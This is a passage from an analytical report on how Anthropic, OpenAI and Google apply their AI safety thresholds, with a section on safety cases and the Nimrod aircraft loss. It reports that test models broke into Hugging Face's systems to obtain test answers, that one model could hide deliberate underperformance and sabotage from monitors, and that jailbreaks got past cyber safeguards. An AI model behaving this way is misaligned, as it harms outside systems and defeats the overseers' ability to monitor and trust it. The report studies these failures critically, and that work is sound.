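| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, with a clarification that AI capabilities must improve twice as fast; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
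| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubled pace of progress that plausibly comes from automated research |

Version 3.0 thus dropped the lower of the two research thresholds, which Opus 4.6 had nearly reached. Anthropic still has to argue that a model won't commit sabotage, because the new version added a threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings and the Risk Reports cover it.

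Doubling the pace is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, for ninefold progress overall. At double the pace, one year has to bring two years' worth of progress, which is 81-fold. Version 3.4 also explicitly excludes the case where AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it by as much. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at its existing pace, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway improvement. That is a defensible reading of the danger, and it also makes the threshold harder to cross.

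Anthropic now presents its findings about misalignment as separate claims, each with its own degree of confidence, as its *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows. For example, Anthropic considers it "unlikely" that the models have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned throughout without Anthropic knowing. The report covers some unreleased models and includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. An assessor can express doubt more easily in this format than in a single pass or fail, but "very unlikely" is still vague.

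METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research, this time with access to a private version and extensive other company data. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR was again stricter than the company about the evidence, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

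Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold crossed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed the doubling in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic found that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

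The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. The company could have waited for firm evidence but chose the stricter reading. Karnofsky's account predicts this choice once the penalty is milder, and the number of thresholds can't explain it because that number had not changed. But Anthropic's models had also become much more capable since February. A company about to sell shares also has its own reasons to disclose such a finding, since investors can sue over risks it has hidden and may be attracted by news that its research is speeding up.

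The distinction between the company and the model could still affect whether Anthropic must get outside review. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 as its current policy. That version requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. If the company has crossed that threshold but none of its models has, Anthropic could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. So far it has invited METR to review its reports anyway.

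## OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. OpenAI still had a similar one in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), which requires a halt at the "Critical" level. OpenAI first applied its lower cybersecurity threshold in February 2026 and its higher one in August 2026.

### High and Critical

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
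| A model reaches this level if it | removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, *or* can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal |
| OpenAI must then | secure the model, protect it against misuse before outside release, and protect against misalignment in large-scale internal use | halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

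A *misaligned* model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging their research. OpenAI decides in advance which automated test scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, but the final finding is a judgement based on all the evidence. Words such as "reasonably", "many" and "novel" leave much to that judgement.

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the group and makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

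The halt triggered by reaching Critical ends once OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it controls how long the halt lasts. Version 2 of the framework gives many examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

OpenAI had already changed its rules in Version 2. Fortune (2025) reported that under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". Version 2 dropped the "low" and "medium" labels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. OpenAI also stopped judging safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, a method it called flawed, and began assessing each safeguard separately.

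Another change mattered more in 2026. The first version had tracked "model autonomy" as a category of danger. Version 2 split up that category and made *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, a research topic. OpenAI thought its account of the risk was not yet mature enough to set a threshold.

### February: a missing safeguard?

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High cybersecurity threshold, but treated it as High because the company could not rule this out.

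The finding depended on three tests, one each for exploiting vulnerabilities, carrying out whole attacks and doing so consistently. OpenAI considers a model for High only if it does well on all three, so adding more tests would make a model look safer. If a truly High model had a 90% chance of passing each test and the results were independent, it would pass all three only 73% of the time. OpenAI partly made up for this by applying the High safeguards even though it believes that passing all three tests does not prove a model is High.

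GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. The gap was much smaller on the 34-challenge consistency test, 90% to 87%, even though OpenAI had ruled out a High rating for the earlier model partly because it lacked consistency.

OpenAI was more generous when it judged the safeguards against misuse. Outside testers had spent 1,375 hours attacking the system that monitors conversations and had found six *universal jailbreaks*, which work on many different harmful requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak got past the safeguards on 78% of a set of prohibited requests. OpenAI still concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimized" the risk. It reasoned that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it could detect and ban people who used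 them, and that it would fix new ones quickly. The ten-hour result weakens the first reason, at least for expert attackers, but not the other two.

The public argument was about misalignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards its own framework required. California law now requires large AI companies to follow the frameworks they publish, so a breach could lead to fines.

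OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy on indirect tests, and that the company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

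The disputed duty is in a table that lists the risks of each capability level in one column and the required safeguards in the next. The safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI's phrase, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", comes from the risk column. There it qualifies a warning that a model able to get around the company's controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk.

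OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose. Safeguards address risks, and according to the table, this risk arises when a model skilled at hacking can also act alone for a long time. A model that loses track of its work after an hour is unlikely to sabotage a research programme.

The framework's text favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI wrote other conditions into the safeguards column, such as limiting the misuse requirement to external deployment, so it could have included the long-range autonomy condition there too. Under long-range autonomy, the framework also proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models that are High in any category. That could mean every High model or only those that also have long-range autonomy. If it means only the autonomous ones, a separate cybersecurity duty limited to autonomous models would add nothing, because the proposal already covers them.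 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, had taken cybersecurity to be the only category that triggers these safeguards. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

An appendix could reconcile the two readings. It lists a lack of autonomous capability as one claim that can *satisfy* the misalignment requirement, and tests of long-range autonomy as evidence for that claim. So even under the stricter reading, OpenAI could have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long.

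OpenAI could not easily show that. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The other evidence was mixed. A US government testing centre saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours, while Irregular, a security company, found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

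OpenAI reads the duty more leniently than the Midas Project does, but its reading is defensible, so this is not a clear breach. Its treatment of the evidence is harder to defend, because it assumed the model had High cyber capability when it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy when it could not properly test for it.

The stricter reading would probably have forced OpenAI to build better monitoring first or restrict its own staff's use of its best coding model. OpenAI therefore had a motive to avoid that reading, but this does not show what the framework's drafters meant in April 2025. Early drafts or internal guidance from that time could settle the question. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

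### July: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

Several critics thought the models had met the Critical threshold, which would have required OpenAI to halt their development. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, as saying that "a plain reading of it would say yes". But Johnston also thought OpenAI could dispute this, because the first half of the threshold requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI might argue that the flaws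 must include the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control over the core of an operating system.

Taken literally, the phrase supports that demand, since "all" includes the worst. But it would also, oddly, exclude a model that could exploit *only* the worst flaws. A more sensible reading is that the model must be able to exploit more than minor flaws. Even then, the break-in alone could not show that the model meets the first half of the threshold, which also requires success against "many" critical systems.

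The critics had a better case under the second half of the threshold, which has no severity requirement. A model meets it by devising and carrying out a "novel" strategy against a "hardened" target when given only a general goal. The models had reportedly worked alone for days and had chosen to attack Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. Whether their strategy was novel and Hugging Face was hardened remained open to argument. But meeting either half was enough to reach the threshold, so OpenAI could not have settled the matter by winning the dispute over severity.

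OpenAI did not publicly make that argument or offer another. It did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish what it learned. In August it repeated that it had assessed Sol as High. It has since described Astra, which was not involved in the incident, as the first model it designated Critical, so it evidently had not given the unreleased model that label. Without OpenAI's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it read the threshold leniently or had evidence that the models did not meet it.

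The incident also damaged OpenAI's defence from February. Johnston argued that a model able to hack Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly answers him by explaining that the company had concentrated its monitoring on its staff's use of models and on its main training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI later said its tests after the break-in showed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it.

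If a model is at least as capable as Sol, the company now requires monitoring for all tests and *reinforcement learning* (RL, training that rewards a model for successful attempts) that involve tools. This applies whether or not the model has been found to have long-range autonomy.

### August: what OpenAI paused

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A later Axios article, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), suggested that this might be the first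 public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer, and not all of the pauses came from the threshold.

| Work paused | When it resumed | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A limited version resumed "fairly quickly", the rest case by case | The Hugging Face break-in |
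| RL training on the latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's | After two weeks, at first on a smaller scale | The break-in; an earlier post also cited Astra's capabilities |
| Astra activities that did not meet new security controls | As OpenAI moved each one to a more secure environment; many were still paused on August 18 | The possible Critical capability |
| The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | August 28 | Both |
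| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still paused on September 1 | Both |

This was only a partial halt, since some Astra training and testing already met the new controls and continued. OpenAI could argue that on August 7 it had found only that Astra might be Critical, and that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, which it was then doing. In February, though, OpenAI had activated its safeguards for High capability when that level was only a possibility.

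OpenAI reported that the pauses caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. The company prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments.

It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI attributed only one pause to the Critical assessment alone, the one on Astra activities that fell short of the new controls. The company might have ordered most of the other pauses after an embarrassing break-in even without a framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed its new measures were part of a wider tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the incident.

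### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On September 1 OpenAI went further, declaring that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account, which is close to the kind of serious flaw Johnston had thought OpenAI might require. The published evidence covers only a few systems, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra had not yet succeeded against "many", but it chose the more cautious reading.

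In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. It gave reasons for its judgment on each of the two dangers it had identified.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI added stricter refusals for accounts it considered risky and expanded its monitoring of those accounts. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI accepted that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

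The second danger was that Astra might attack something without being asked. OpenAI built tests based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without their usual cyber safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also deployed monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. For its own work with Astra, it added stricter isolation, encryption of the model and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

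Much of this evidence compares Astra with Sol. A model that can do more damage needs better safeguards than its predecessor just to keep the risk the same, so an improvement on Sol does not show that the safeguards are good enough. About one in twelve of the jailbreaks still got past Astra's own refusals, so the other layers have to stop those. The cheating test resembles an incident OpenAI already knew about, and the next incident may look different.

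OpenAI also disclosed a result that counted against release. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI argued that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that the problem might be largely confined to tasks needing little reasoning. It regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. This argument is reasonable if the alignment tests are reliable, but Astra's ability to hide underperformance is one reason to doubt them.

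The framework would have let OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival had released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided OpenAI said so publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not rely on this clause. It released Astra because its own leaders judged the safeguards adequate. It is also somewhat unclear who was doing the assessments by then. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

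OpenAI's formal finding that Astra was Critical is only weak evidence against the idea that severe penalties make assessors lenient, because the penalty had become fairly mild by then. OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards, restarted the largest training run and prepared the model for release, so the finding was no longer likely to cause a long halt. The decision of August 6 is better evidence of strictness, because OpenAI could not then have been sure how long the delay would last. Fear of blame probably contributed, since critics were already asking why the July models were not Critical. Astra's test results may also have made any other conclusion hard to justify.

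The number of criteria explains none of these changes, because OpenAI had the same three risk areas and two levels in February, July and August. The strength of the evidence, the burden of the stricter reading and the amount of public attention did vary.

### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. Version 2 still seems to be in force, and OpenAI used that version's Critical threshold word for word when it assessed Astra. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, is a separate document about legal compliance, and OpenAI said then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

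There are therefore no new thresholds to compare with the old ones. OpenAI has said only that the revision will bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and better reflect what future models can do. In February it also promised to make the "in conjunction with" condition explicit. That change would make the duty looser than it is on the Midas Project's reading, but adding the monitoring that OpenAI now requires would make the framework stricter.

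The delay matters because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it developed, assessed and released such a model under a version that has no Critical standard for safeguards. It has described many of the protections it used, most recently in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November, but these descriptions don't set a standard that the next model could fail.

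On November 30 OpenAI proposed that AI companies adopt shared thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, the area where Astra had got worse. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would lie or what evidence would be enough to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

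## Safety cases, from the Nimrod aircraft to AI models

OpenAI's November proposal leaves open how a company would show that its safeguards work. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft answer a similar question with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, nuclear operators have had to write them since a 1965 law. Oil companies followed after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

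Under older safety laws, the regulator listed precautions and the operator followed them. An operator that writes a safety case has to work out itself what could go wrong and argue that its precautions are enough. The operator usually knows its system better than any regulator does, but it also wants to conclude that the system is safe.

### How the argument works

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this model cannot seriously help a novice attack a hospital's computers". It then breaks that claim into subclaims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each.

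| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The company has considered all the important ways to misuse the model | Interviews with security experts, records of past attacks |
| The tests are easier than a real attack, so a model that fails them would also fail at the real thing | A comparison of the test tasks with real attacks |
| The testers got the model to do its best | Results with different prompts, tools and extra training |
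| The model fails the tests | Scores |

The first three subclaims are versions of assumptions that *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says AI companies should state and defend. Only the last subclaim is precise. A low score means little unless the other three hold, and competent assessors could disagree about what counts as an important misuse or a model's best effort.

The top claim needs all four subclaims, so this argument works like an all-must-pass rule. Suppose a safety case has ten necessary subclaims and the author is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the power 10, or about 60%. If nobody knows how the doubts are related, the author can only be sure that the chance is at least 50%, because in the worst case the ten 5% doubts don't overlap and add up to 50%. If only one mistake could make any subclaim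 false, and it would make all ten false, the chance stays at 95%.

An argument can look sound at every step and still have a good chance of being wrong somewhere. The arithmetic is similar to that of the false fails discussed earlier, but here the danger is a false pass.

To be 90% confident in the top claim, the author needs about 99% confidence in each of the ten subclaims. More evidence might justify that, but an author short of time could also write 99% where 95% would be honest, and outsiders would struggle to catch it. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. People who propose these methods usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of testing them. An author with a long list of subclaims is therefore tempted to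 be optimistic about each one, even if the penalty for failing stays the same.

Some safety cases make two arguments, either of which would be enough. A company might argue that its model cannot help with an attack, and that its safeguards would block the help if it could. If the company is 80% confident in each argument, its overall confidence is 96% when the doubts are independent and at least 80% however they are related. A strong argument about safeguards can then make up for a weak one about capability, much as in a compensatory rule.

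*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats probability as only one of four ways to assess a safety case. The other three are checking the logic, looking for objections that could defeat the argument, and examining the risks that remain. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining doubt is serious enough to change the decision. This standard is demanding, and someone still has to judge which doubts are serious.

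### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage into a compartment called a dry bay, and ignited on a hot-air pipe.

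The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

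The engineers were supposed to *classify* each hazard by its likelihood and severity, and *close* it once they had shown that the risk was acceptable. BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, according to the review's executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot-air pipe, was both open and unclassified. For many of the open hazards, BAE had recommended only vague "further work".

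At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. The project team later classified the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought was plainly wrong.

The safety case also contained basic errors about the aircraft, several of which the Military Aviation Authority describes in its manual.

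| Entry in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and put out a fire in the compartment | The compartment had no such equipment |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducting had none |
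| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

These errors went beyond lenient readings, because no defensible meaning of "fire suppression system" covers a compartment without one. A simple check would have exposed them, just as one would have exposed the ethics board's mistaken belief that the FDA had cleared a fictitious device. A mechanic could have corrected most of them, but the crews at the Nimrod's base did not know that the safety case existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site.

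The project team's leader, Baber, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable" and should have graded it higher, Army Technology reported. A higher grade would have required further action, which gave the team a possible motive for leniency. But the review puts more weight on the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led the people involved to treat the safety case as paperwork.

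This assumption differs from reluctance to trigger a penalty because nobody appears to have assessed H73 properly. It is closer to NASA's growing comfort with O-ring damage and foam loss. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave listed twelve parallels between the Nimrod and Columbia accidents, including "normalisation of deviance". BAE's silence about the open hazards was different because it was deliberate and BAE had a contract to complete.

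The safety case's length also did some harm. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases often gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and overwhelmed readers with detail. Even so, the open hazards should have prevented the sign-off, however many there were. By signing off anyway, the ministry and QinetiQ in effect counted unfinished items as passes, just as ethics boards in effect treat a criterion as met when they approve a study without discussing it.

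### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is partly to blame. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she criticised the growing reliance on safety cases. Her main objection is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek out and believe evidence for a conclusion one already holds. Engineers whose job is to argue that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's findings about the Nimrod.

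Leveson prefers to make companies follow a set process. In a 2014 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson argued that such a process avoids confirmation bias because the company doesn't choose which information to give the regulator and cannot ignore unfavourable evidence. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reported research suggesting that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

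Defenders answer partly from experience. Peter Ladkin (2014) asked on the same mailing list why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who assess civil aircraft do not suffer from it badly. Another post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, described companies that present the same arguments about the same equipment to civil aviation assessors and to safety case assessors, and reported seeing no systematic bias among the safety case assessors. Both posts give the impressions of people who know the field, but neither offers a measurement.

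Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, gives a more positive defence. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, and any body of evidence depends on assumptions and judgements that often go unstated. A developer making a safety case has to write these down, so that someone else can challenge them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticism, such as the claim that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project, but find the worry about confirmation bias credible.

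A set process removes some of the company's freedom to select evidence, but somebody still has to judge the results. Managers can also waive fixed requirements, as NASA's did thousands of times with the shuttle's fail-safe rule. The Nimrod accident doesn't settle the argument either, because nobody knows what a different method would have found. A fair test would have one team argue that an aircraft is safe and another argue that it is unsafe, then compare the hazards each found.

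Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", shorten them, and have the operator rather than outside consultants write them. In a December statement, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The new name did not last, at least in the title of the military regulator's manual.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors to watch for a "good news culture". It has found that when operators fall back on expert judgement, the judgement usually supports the claim, although experts should sometimes conclude that a plant needs improvement. This suggests checking for leniency by counting how often expert judgement goes against the operator across many safety cases. If it almost never does, that is suspicious, just as it is when hardly any exam scores fall just below the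 pass mark.

### Arguments about AI models

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three common types of safety case for advanced AI. A company can argue that its model lacks the dangerous capability (*inability*), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it (*control*), or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (*alignment*). As models improve, companies will find inability harder to show and will have to rely more on the other two.

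Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list ten assumptions behind arguments based on AI tests. Three concern existing models and appear in the table of subclaims above. The other seven concern forecasts about future models, such as the assumption that warning signs will appear early enough for the company to stop. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make companies publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

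This would be an all-must-pass rule with a long list of vague criteria and a very severe penalty. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think several of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, especially for models that act on their own. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to stop frontier development at once, and one who thought a halt was excessive would be tempted to call weak justifications "adequate". The proposal guards against this mainly through outside reviewers, who would have less to lose from a halt than the company would.

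Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes safety cases. It sets capability thresholds called *Critical Capability Levels*. One covers models that help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, a criterion that leaves a lot to judgement. If a model reaches a level for misuse, Google prepares a safety case for the model's safeguards, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. In September 2025, Google extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced levels for AI research.

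Google also uses *alert thresholds*, which are meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google found that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, so the framework did not require a safety case for that risk.

That finding may have been correct, since an alert threshold is supposed to trigger early. But under such a policy, the company writes a safety case only after deciding that a model has reached a vague threshold, so it has a reason to read the threshold leniently and avoid the safety case altogether. Companies do not always do this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

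### Judging the argument as a whole

A safety case with a real second line of defence can relieve the pressure on a single criterion. An assessor who doubts that a model is incapable of an attack can record that doubt and rely on the safeguards. She has less reason to exaggerate the argument that the model is incapable, because admitting that the argument is weak does not automatically block the release.

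If a safety case depends on every one of its subclaims, a single failed subclaim defeats it, even when the assessor judges the argument as a whole. Excellent test scores, for example, cannot make up for overlooking the most likely kind of attack. An assessor who finds such a case "adequate overall" may be letting strong subclaims offset a weak one. The assessor is then reading the word "adequate" leniently instead of the subclaim, which is harder for an outsider to notice.

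ONR has seen two versions of this problem. In large projects, staff sometimes approve many documents one at a time and then assume the whole case is sound because each part has been signed. Operators also build in a safety margin for one uncertainty and later use it to excuse another. An AI company could use the same margin twice in this way, through steps that might each sound reasonable. It could choose tests much easier than a real attack to allow for poor prompting, then dismiss a high score because the tests were easy.

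Kelly also warns of the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after they have finished the design. By then, an honest account of a problem may force a redesign that nobody can afford, so the engineers explain why the system is acceptable despite the problem. The Military Aviation Authority advises starting early, while the findings can still change the design. An AI company could do the same by writing the first version of its safety case before the main training run. The criteria would be the same as at the end, but failing one would be much less expensive.

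The written argument at least gives critics something to examine. METR could find the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic showed how its conclusion depended on the survey. A company could make this easier by marking which subclaims must all hold, which ones back each other up, and what result would make the company abandon each one.

### Outside readers

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The table compares the median company with a *peer ceiling*, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practices found across all twelve.

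| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The gap in governance is the most telling, because appointing a risk officer or an auditor requires no new science.

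The scores measure written commitments, so a careless company with a detailed document could outscore a careful one with a thin document. SaferAI also chose the standard itself, and few young industries would score highly against nuclear power. The scoring is also compensatory, so good governance can raise the total of a company that has no plan for unknown risks. But the graders had little reason to be lenient, because they had no release of their own at stake and a low score doesn't block anyone else's.

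Bengio and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 experts, reported in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. They also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Independent assessment alone cannot solve that problem, because an honest outsider may pass a model that hides what it can do as readily as the company would.

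### What the law lets outsiders do

California's Senate Bill 53 holds large developers to their own published frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes the bill as letting companies design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

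| Rules | In force | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The attorney general can seek fines; the law requires no routine audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and face fines for violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent auditors must examine large developers every year from 2028 |
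| European Union, AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents, test models and order restrictions or a recall |

California's fines reach $1 million per violation, which is small beside the cost of delaying a major model. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely reads a vague threshold in its own favour could therefore be safe from that part of the law.

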